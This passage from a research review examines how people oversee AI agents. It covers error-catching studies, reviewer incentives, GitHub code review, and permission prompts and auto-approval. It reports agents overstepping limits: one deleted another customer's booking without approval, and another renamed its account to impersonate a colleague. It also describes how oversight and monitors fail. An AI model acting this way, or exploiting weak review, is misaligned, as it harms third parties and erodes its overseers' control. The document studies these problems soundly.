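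These are failure rates for the person and the agent together, so they do not show what share of the agent's mistakes people caught. Some participants saw a flaw and accepted it. One received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. The right answer sometimes depended on the user. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this each wanted to handle it differently.

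### A better display that caught no more errors

In the second study, participants looked at tasks the agent had finished and judged whether its answers were right. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's steps as linked boxes. The Citation display was a short written explanation with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met.

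| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

The Specification did best, but people spent longer on it, and each display came with different tasks. Its tasks may simply have been easier.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the Specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

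People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that they found 13 of 24 errors with each display. The difference of two came from correct answers that people rejected when using the old display. The new display therefore didn't help people find more errors, as it was meant to, although it did help them find some errors faster.

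Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67. A correction for small samples, which exaggerate effects, lowers this to 0.65, and the researchers write it as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Across all answers, the new display saved only 12 seconds (−0.29), and its effect on accuracy was 0.18.

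The largest effect was on people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, which rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (Hedges' g of 0.85). With the old display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones (3.6 against 5.0), so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both (4.8 and 4.7), so doubt no longer helped them spot errors. The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

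With only 12 people, all these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on errors found runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, so the true effect could be very large or zero. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, and the one for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because they treat several judgments by one person as if they came from different people. The time comparison is also weakened because people may have found different errors with each display.

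A study of twelve people can show that experienced users can miss mistakes with the full record in front of them, and how those users explain their decisions. It is too small to establish which display is best, or whether reviewers generally catch a third of errors or two thirds.

### Flawed code that passes its tests

A larger experiment shows more clearly where checking fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent flaw: it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

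Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent flaws (39%) and recognised another four without managing to fix them, for a detection rate of 45%. They readily identified the visible failures, but the study gives no repair rate for these. A high rate would mean little anyway, because participants could not submit their work until the tests passed. Detection and repair rates don't apply to the code that was already correct.

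How often people fixed a silent flaw depended heavily on the flaw. In a billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed the error. In a timetable task, the agent merged two classes if one began just as the other ended, and only 1 of 12 people fixed it. A different set of flaws could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%.

People who missed a flaw rarely suspected that they had. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unrepaired flaw, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high as when they had repaired the flaw.

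Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each of the 71 tasks:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the flaw but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the flaw | 28 |

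In 37 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, people had done more than the compulsory tests, but most of their checks could not have revealed the flaw. In the billing task, a good check was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" would not necessarily show anything wrong. An office that records only whether somebody checked would count all 37 tasks as reviewed.

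Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners repaired 17% of silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they recognised the flaw (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they presumably spent some of that time fixing it.

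After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. The repair rate then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

Reviewers at work might do better or worse than the participants. They may know the work well and care more about the result. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to justify much effort, and Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly complain that most controlled studies in the field use artificial checking tasks. On the other hand, four of the six tasks contained an error, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would normally be of a good agent.

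If auditors missed the same share of errors as these programmers, the number of clean audits needed for a 1% error limit would rise from the 299 calculated earlier to about 760.

### People who compare sources find more mistakes

*From Review to Reuse*, the September 2026 study mentioned in the previous section, found similar results for office tasks. Its 20 participants, all regular users of AI agents, checked an agent's work in 46 sessions. Every run contained a mistake. In one run, the agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates.

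| How people checked | Sessions in which they judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No visible check | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at a diagram of the agent's steps | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both, without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources with each other | 17 of 23 |

People who compared sources checked the output against the original instructions, or reran one of the agent's steps to see whether the result matched. People who looked only at the output tended to check that the expected files and entries existed. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed that the screening had worked.

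People chose for themselves how to check, so the difference between 1 in 10 and 17 in 23 does not prove that comparing sources caused the better results. Careful people may have compared sources more often, and some people may have started comparing only to confirm something odd they had already noticed. The mistakes also differed in difficulty. People caught a missing spreadsheet page in 9 of 11 sessions but the duplicate reviews in only 2 of 11, so a method could look good because people happened to use it on easier mistakes.

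The researchers did control who could see the diagram. Each person worked both with and without it, in varying order, which makes the results much better evidence of cause and effect. People judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. The diagram helped most when the mistake was visible in the structure of the task. When the agent had sent the wrong set of news articles to a team's chat channel, 5 of 6 people noticed with the diagram and 1 of 6 without it. It helped least when the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as being in Europe, which 3 of 6 people noticed with the diagram and 2 of 6 without it.

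Every run contained a mistake, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore cannot show whether the diagram also led people to see problems in good work.

### Why a sensible process looks like proof

When participants in Microsoft's second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, so the result was probably correct. But a sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result. Any sensible plan for the aquarium task includes the step "Find the price of a child's ticket", whether the agent then finds the price or makes one up.

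This may explain why a diagram of the agent's steps did badly in Microsoft's study but well in the later one. A diagram makes it easier to notice a missing step or one that leads to the wrong place, but it can also make a badly executed step look finished. The later study's diagram let people open each step, inspect its inputs and outputs, and run it again, so they could test the work as well as see its outline.

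People can also trust supporting evidence too readily. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In Microsoft's studies, people accepted wrong answers partly because the display showed evidence for each requirement. One participant pointed out that reviewers who follow an agent's citations retrace the agent's own path and learn nothing about the sources it never opened. A reviewer of the aquarium task would do better to open the price list separately, or to estimate the saving before reading the agent's answer.

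People can also trust an AI too little, so trusting it less is not a complete solution. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it did no better on average than those who could not. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own, although both often relied on the same information, which made agreement between them weaker evidence than it seemed.

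### When mistakes become rare

A reviewer who has seen many good results in a row may stop looking for bad ones. The programming experiment offers weak evidence of this. People repaired 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but several participants said that a failure had made them more careful.

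The evidence from medical images is stronger. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Across the experiments, as cancerous cells became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

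Inattention may not be the main reason for the misses. The students knew how many cancerous cells to expect, and a doubtful cell is more likely to be harmless when cancer is rare. People who are paying full attention may therefore demand stronger evidence before calling something an error. That makes sense if misses and false alarms are equally harmful, but it is dangerous if a miss is much worse.

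Adding reviewers does not necessarily help either. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote among seven students missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did, because most of the students leaned towards judging cells non-cancerous. An organisation that adds a second or third reviewer to catch more mistakes should investigate whenever any one of them objects, and accept more false alarms.

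Epping and colleagues also tried a remedy with 290 people who labelled images of cells on a medical app for small prizes. The app revealed the right answer for a third of the images. Among the rest, 20% of the cells were cancerous in every group. When the share of cancerous cells in the images with revealed answers was raised from 20% to 50%, bringing the overall share to about 30%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

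None of these people were reviewing an agent's work. If the effect does carry over, then when an agent improves, errors in the delivered work will fall by a smaller proportion than the agent's own error rate. For example, if an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 5% but its reviewers start missing 60% of errors instead of 40%, the share of results with a missed error falls only from 4% to 3%.

### Paying people to stay alert

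Reviewers may also look less carefully because they gain little from being careful. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an economic model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which this problem gets worse as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a more general version.

Suppose an employer cannot see how hard a reviewer works, and pays a reward R for each correct result. The agent is wrong with probability p, a careful check finds a share d of its errors, and the effort of checking is worth c dollars to the reviewer. A check raises the chance of earning the reward by p × d, so the reviewer gains by checking only if

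R > c / (p × d)

If a check costs the reviewer $10 in effort and finds 80% of errors, the reward has to be more than $125 when the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and more than $1,250 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The employer also pays this reward for nearly every result, since most are correct whether or not anyone checks them.

Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the results can avoid this problem entirely, because the payment needed to keep reviewers working rises without limit as the agent's error rate approaches zero. For more elaborate rules, though, the minimum payment they prove necessary rises much more slowly than in this example. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm could rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged, or drop human review and accept occasional failures.

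The formula also implies cheaper remedies. Cachon recommends making inspection easier, which lowers c. Firms can also direct reviewers to results that are more likely to be wrong, which raises p. In the earlier example of selective review, 20% of all results contained an error, compared with 48% of those the software sent to a person. If a check still costs $10, this difference reduces the reward needed from $62.50 to about $26.

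Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If the employer plants an error in 5% of results, a bonus of just over $250 makes it worthwhile for a reviewer to do a check that costs them $10. A careful reviewer earns this bonus on 4% of results, so the average payment is about $10 per result, however reliable the agent is. Planting errors would also make mistakes less rare, which might help reviewers notice them.

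Planting errors in an agent's work only works as a test if reviewers cannot tell the planted errors from real ones. Reusing mistakes that the agent has made before would help. The employer also has to remove every planted error that a reviewer misses, or those errors will reach the client.

Bastani and Cachon's conclusion comes from a theoretical model, and real reviewers do not work only for bonuses. Most of the programmers in the experiment above, who were paid for their time, checked more than they had to. They mainly struggled to know what to check, so a larger bonus might have led them to rerun the same uninformative example many more times.

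### Whether reviewing makes people worse at it

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" from 1983. When a machine does the routine work, its operator loses practice and stops following the details, but still has to take over when a difficult problem arises. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, because these supervisors spend less time gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems themselves.

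The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder. This is a hypothesis, and the paper does not document a case of it. But with the Microsoft display, people became surer of wrong answers without catching more of them, which shows that approval can be a poor signal.

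The argument about skill has two steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first step, that less skilled people make worse reviewers, fits the differences between beginners and advanced programmers. The second is that supervising agents reduces skill. Mitchell and colleagues support this mainly with research on AI use in general, including people's own reports and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. A programmer interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* also complained of getting rusty. But measuring a lasting loss of skill would require following reviewers for months, which none of the experiments in this section did.

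Reviewers may improve if they look for flaws in an agent's code and learn which ones they missed, whereas accepting the code unread gives them no practice. The programmers' repair rate nearly doubled after they saw their first results. This is only a short-term gain, but it is evidence against the idea that reviewing must make people worse at reviewing.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that following an agent through a long series of actions is harder than judging a page of search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The programming experiment partly supports both sides. People improved quickly when they learned about their mistakes, but those with more experience with agents were no better at finding flaws. In ordinary use, people may never discover what they missed,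 so they have little to learn from.

The evidence is mixed on another objection, that better tools will solve the problem. The diagram in *From Review to Reuse* roughly doubled the rate of correct judgments, but Microsoft's new display did not change the number of errors found. Mitchell and colleagues think tools are necessary but doubt they will be enough, since a tired or unskilled reviewer can misread even a good explanation.

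A third objection is that review will become unnecessary as agents become more reliable and better aligned. Mitchell and colleagues answer that regulations now require oversight, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. Their answer is convincing where a mistake could do serious harm. It is weaker for routine work, where, as earlier sections showed, an agent can become so accurate that review is no longer worthwhile.

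Their practical proposals do not depend on settling this dispute. They suggest that reviewers record their own answer before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, and take breaks or change tasks when they start missing planted errors. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Some of these measures would slow the work down, and early research suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much. Tracking how many errors each reviewer misses is also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the records to judge staff instead of improving the review.

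## Records from organisations that use agents

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and told people to check the work. Organisations that use agents decide for themselves what to check. Their records show fairly well how often people step in, but not how long people spend checking or what they miss.

### How often a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of how people who build agents run them. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. They based their main results on the 86 responses that described a system already in use or in a pilot. They found participants through their own contacts, events linked to Berkeley, an online course and social media, so they treat the results as a description of how leading teams work, not as an estimate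 of how common each practice is.

Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. An agent writing the brief on three companies could take ten steps to open the filings, copy six figures and work out the margins, so most of these systems would stop for a person by about that point.

The number of steps doesn't show what the person then does, which could range from answering a question to checking the whole result. In one case from the interviews, an agent recommends repairs to a live computer system and an engineer approves them. In another, an agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians in a fixed order, looking up the patient's coverage before it assesses medical need and risks. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the order of work in advance like this. Only one let its agent explore freely,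 and that agent worked in an isolated copy of the system with automatic tests.

The study's best-known figure is that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". It comes from a question that only 31 people answered, and they could choose several methods. About 23 chose human checking, 16 chose an AI model that judges the agent's work, and 13 chose fixed rules. Human checking was the most common method, but the answers don't show how many teams relied on it more than on the others. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The question also covered tests during development, so some of this checking happened before the agent did any real work.

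All the interviewed teams that used an AI judge combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each result, and low-confidence results go to an expert. Experts also check a random sample of the high-confidence results, which would otherwise be released unchecked. This is the extra safeguard for selective review described earlier.

Pan and colleagues learned less about what review costs. Of the respondents who gave reasons for using agents, 72% said they wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, but only 39% of teams compared their agent with the software or people it might replace. Some teams they interviewed said their agents were ten times faster than people, but the GDPval figures showed that such an advantage can almost disappear once review is counted. Waiting for a reviewer may do less harm, because 15 of the 20 agents could work in the background, some of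 them overnight.

### The work of overseeing an agent

Interviews with software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, published in June 2026, show that much of this work happens before the agent starts. One developer keeps a file of instructions that explains the code to the agent, and called it the most important asset in the process. Another keeps a list of things the agent must never delete. Several break a large job into pieces that they can test separately, and one takes over writing the hardest few lines of code when the agent's plan repeatedly fails to address the problem. Others just use the default settings.

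All of this preparation counts as labour time. A company that measures labour only from when the reviewer opens the finished code will leave it out, and may conclude that careful preparation adds no labour cost.

Developers reviewing finished code found it harder to understand when they had not written it, and one spent quite a while working through an agent's code just to change something like a font size. Asking the agent for a correction could also mean reviewing everything again, because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing the problem. If a full review takes 20 minutes, two rounds of corrections can bring the total to an hour. Correcting the agent while it was still running didn't help much either. One developer found that the agent rarely recovered, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

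How closely people checked the code depended on what it was for. One developer approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Most developers also took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed summaries or lists of functions, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when their results matched.

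In the experiments in the previous section, people who relied on passed tests or a look at the output missed many mistakes, which is a reason to worry about these shortcuts. Agreement between two agents is also weak evidence if they tend to make the same errors. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough, but a person would still have to review the tests to make sure they covered everything the customer wanted.

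Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because nobody has time to follow everything an agent does. They did not measure how much time each one saves or how many errors reviewers miss by using it. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, at well-funded companies, in the summer of 2025. People who delegate a whole day's work may need to watch the agent more closely.

### Code review on GitHub

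Software is the best-recorded kind of agent work, because the website GitHub keeps a public history of many projects. An agent or a person proposes a change in a "pull request". The project's maintainers can then comment on it, ask for revisions, and either merge it into the code or close it.

Review of agents' code has become much more common on public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without a review fell from over 50% early in the study to about 12% by February 2026. The share for people's pull requests stayed at around 14%.

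Over the whole period, projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without a review, compared with 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for each type. The study suggests that maintainers skip review where the risk seems low. Skipping review of tests may be a mistake, though, because a faulty test can let faulty code through for years, particularly if developers don't read code because it passed its tests.

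Other research gives very different review rates. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. But in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only 1,249 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, or 11%, had no human comment. That study covered only popular projects, which probably have more people available to review. It also counted comments, and a person can comment without checking the change.

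The times are just as hard to interpret. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), maintainers or their software merged 57.7% of accepted agent pull requests within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes leaves little time for a careful review, but the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, as some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants did, and GitHub would have no record of that. The 2.2 hours include any time the pull request spent waiting for somebody to look at it. GitHub stores the time of each comment but not how long the reviewer spent reading, so these records show elapsed time but not labour time.

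### Acceptance and later defects

Maintainers merged 61% of the 11,048 pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divided projects' development into four stages and found that acceptance peaked at 68.2% in the third rather than rising steadily. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two comparisons in which maintainers accepted agents' work less often than people's. One is fairly convincing because it compared pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to others by the same people on the same projects.

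Maintainers reject pull requests for many reasons, so the rejected share is not the agents' error rate. The same paper cites research that found many rejections happened because a reviewer never finished the review or somebody had already made the same change. Most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines of code, so their history often doesn't show whether anything was wrong with them.

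Acceptance of a pull request is also a poor measure of whether its code is correct. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, which found that an author's earlier contact with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the quality of the code afterwards.

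That leaves little good evidence on later defects. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a software vendor's summary of other research, reports that companies using more AI released less stable software in both 2024 and 2025. This is a correlation, and companies that adopt AI quickly may also release software more often or take more risks, either of which could cause more failures. A better test would follow reviewed and unreviewed agent code of similar difficulty for several months and count the defects in each.

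### How the delay moves to reviewers

Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 30. The team then starts using agents and writes 40. It can deliver only the 30 that get reviewed, so output rises by half while the queue grows by ten changes a week. After four weeks, 40 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than a week. A faster agent would only make the queue grow faster. Waits rise steeply as reviewers get busier, even before the team writes more than they can review, as the queueing formula in an earlier section showed.

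The company studied by He and colleagues seems to have moved in this direction, with the load on each reviewer doubling as output rose. Encore reports that AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times as long for a first review as those written by people. It also reports that 32.7% of the AI-generated requests are accepted, compared with 84.4% of those written by people.

The GitHub data seem to contradict this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agents' accepted pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month of the study. Both findings could be right. Suppose maintainers merge 60 of an agent's 100 changes after five minutes without a review, and the other 40 wait ten hours for a reviewer. The median is then five minutes. If every change written by a person takes two hours, the agent looks much faster, even though its reviewed changes take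 five times as long as a person's. Time to merge also excludes changes that maintainers reject or ignore. For a company that reviews all its code, the wait for a first review is a more useful measure, although Encore's figure for it needs confirmation from a source with no commercial interest.

Reviewers may soon have much more to check. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week, so they could have three or more finished results to check at the same time. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had given Codex a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

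### Google's and OpenAI's own figures

Companies that build agents also publish some figures about their own work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that developers review this code after the AI generates it. AI's share of Google's new code was 25% in October 2024.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but that people remained involved. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. AI could still have written most of the code, because a developer can direct a change without typing much of it.

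The 88% is a share of changes, not of working time, so the guidance could have taken a few minutes per change or several hours. It is also not a review rate, because somebody may well have checked the other 12% before the company used them. The same report found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. A human bottleneck could explain this, but so could a shortage of computing power or slow experiments.

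OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The ten-step limit that Pan and colleagues found in 2025 is a poor guide to what the newest agents can do, although many organisations may still choose to keep it.

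The need for people also depends on the type of work. OpenAI estimated that agents succeed without help 79% of the time when monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs a finished model for users. An organisation that set one review rule for both would either waste time on the monitoring or take too many risks with the code.

OpenAI also reports that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a researcher worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean researchers produced 3.1 times as much. Several agents can run at once, and they can spend hours on work that a researcher later throws away.

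### The MIT invoice study

Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* describes a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the few controlled tests outside software on a company's own kind of work. Teo and a co-author worked with a company that handles over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a group of agents that investigates faulty invoices and resolves the problems. When the agents can't resolve a problem, they write a summary and a recommendation for a person.

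The researchers tried four combinations of AI models on the same 44 test invoices and measured accuracy, computation and time. The most expensive combination resolved 40 invoices (91%) without human help, a budget combination resolved 42, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Every failure came from checking for duplicate invoices, which required weighing five competing rules at once. The strongest model was indecisive on borderline cases that a more constrained model marked as duplicates.

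These differences are small. If the most expensive and mid-priced combinations were equally good and disagreed on four invoices, all four would favour the same combination by chance one time in eight. Even the perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6.6%. Teo says 44 invoices are too few for a final ranking.

The computation results are more useful to a company planning such a system. One combination, which kept the expensive reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents, needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model first had to clean up badly extracted text. Adding a supervising agent that could send work back for another attempt made the system slower and used more computation, but the system resolved exactly the same invoices. Teo thinks this kind of automatic checking might help with more ambiguous invoices.

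Teo did not measure how long people would take to review the escalated cases or how often they would make mistakes. These factors could matter more than the price of the models. If a person needed ten minutes for each invoice the agents left unresolved, the most expensive combination would require about 1,500 hours of labour per 100,000 invoices.

The success rate also counts two very different outcomes as failures. Asking a person about a possible duplicate invoice takes a few minutes, while paying the invoice twice may lose the company the whole amount. A model with a lower success rate could be the better choice if most of its failures were requests for help. To compare the combinations, the company would have to count wrong decisions and escalations separately and measure how long people spent on the escalations.

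The amount of this labour varies between the company's regional divisions. According to its existing records, one division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention and another processes 67%, so people handle 3% of invoices in the first and 33% in the second.

### Why such records can mislead

Teo attributes the gap between those divisions to complications in the second one, such as suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that the existing systems can't process. People handle more invoices there because more of the invoices are difficult, so the gap doesn't mean that the division manages its work badly.

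The same problem can make useful review look harmful. Suppose a company has 500 risky code changes and 500 routine ones. Without review, 12% of the risky changes and 2% of the routine ones would cause a fault. The company reviews only the risky changes, which halves their fault rate to 6%. In its records, reviewed changes will fail three times as often as unreviewed ones, although review prevented 30 faults. Adjusting statistically for the type and size of a change helps, but reviewers often respond to warning signs that the records don't contain. A company could learn more by choosing at random which routine changes to review, and later checking both the reviewed and unreviewed ones for faults.

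The records also omit errors that reviewers miss, unless somebody discovers them later, which can take a long time in some fields. Pan and colleagues describe an AI agent used in insurance whose mistakes become known only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

Evidence of an error may already be in the agent's log. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs, mostly on benchmark questions. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence that the agent was mistaken before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer until the run ended. A company that counted only completed tasks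 would record this as one failure and might never notice the renamed account.

Organisations choose what to publish. Pan and colleagues could interview only teams whose companies allowed it, and they set out to study successful systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues relied heavily on one company, partly because confidentiality agreements discouraged developers elsewhere from taking part. The company in the invoice study asked not to be named. Public GitHub projects avoid this problem because anyone can inspect their failures too. However, their maintainers are often free to ignore a stranger's pull request, while an employee who receives an agent's work from a colleague usually has to do something with it.

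## Approving risky actions and what incidents show about safety

An agent can harm somebody while completing its task, and a record of completed tasks would still count that task as a success. ASD (2026), an Australian government security agency, describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

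A payment, deletion or disclosure may be impossible to correct, unlike a wrong figure in a report, so a person has to check it before the agent acts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, approval before action is the only kind of control that pauses the agent while a person decides.

### Which actions need approval

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. It now also has an "auto mode", in which another AI model approves actions instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without this check because that changes nothing. It can also freely edit files in the project folder, because developers can restore earlier versions. Commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewing model.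 Its instructions are to block actions that destroy data, send it outside the organisation, weaken security or affect systems that other people share.

OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's computer, and needs approval to act outside it. Users can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval.

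In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about agent permissions. They found that 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. While 56.1% would never give an agent administrator access, 61.7% would never let it see sensitive data. Reading a medical record doesn't change it, but the disclosure can't be undone, so a rule that covers only changes would miss some irreversible harm.

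### Why a quick decision can cause a long delay

Answering an approval request usually takes little time, but the agent stops until somebody does. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that connect an AI model to its tools, and found that four would wait indefinitely for an answer. If an agent asks permission at 12:05 and the analyst returns from lunch at 1 p.m., a 16-second decision delays the work by about 55 minutes. An agent that asks just after everyone has gone home may get nothing more done until morning.

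Frequent prompts also take up people's time. Answering 720 of them at 16 seconds each would take over three hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though these customers may already have been more productive.

### How often users approve requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. The figure in an earlier post was 93%. Users reject the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

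Users let through more than the 97% figure suggests, because it covers only the requests that appear on screen. About 62% of users have at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

Users hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

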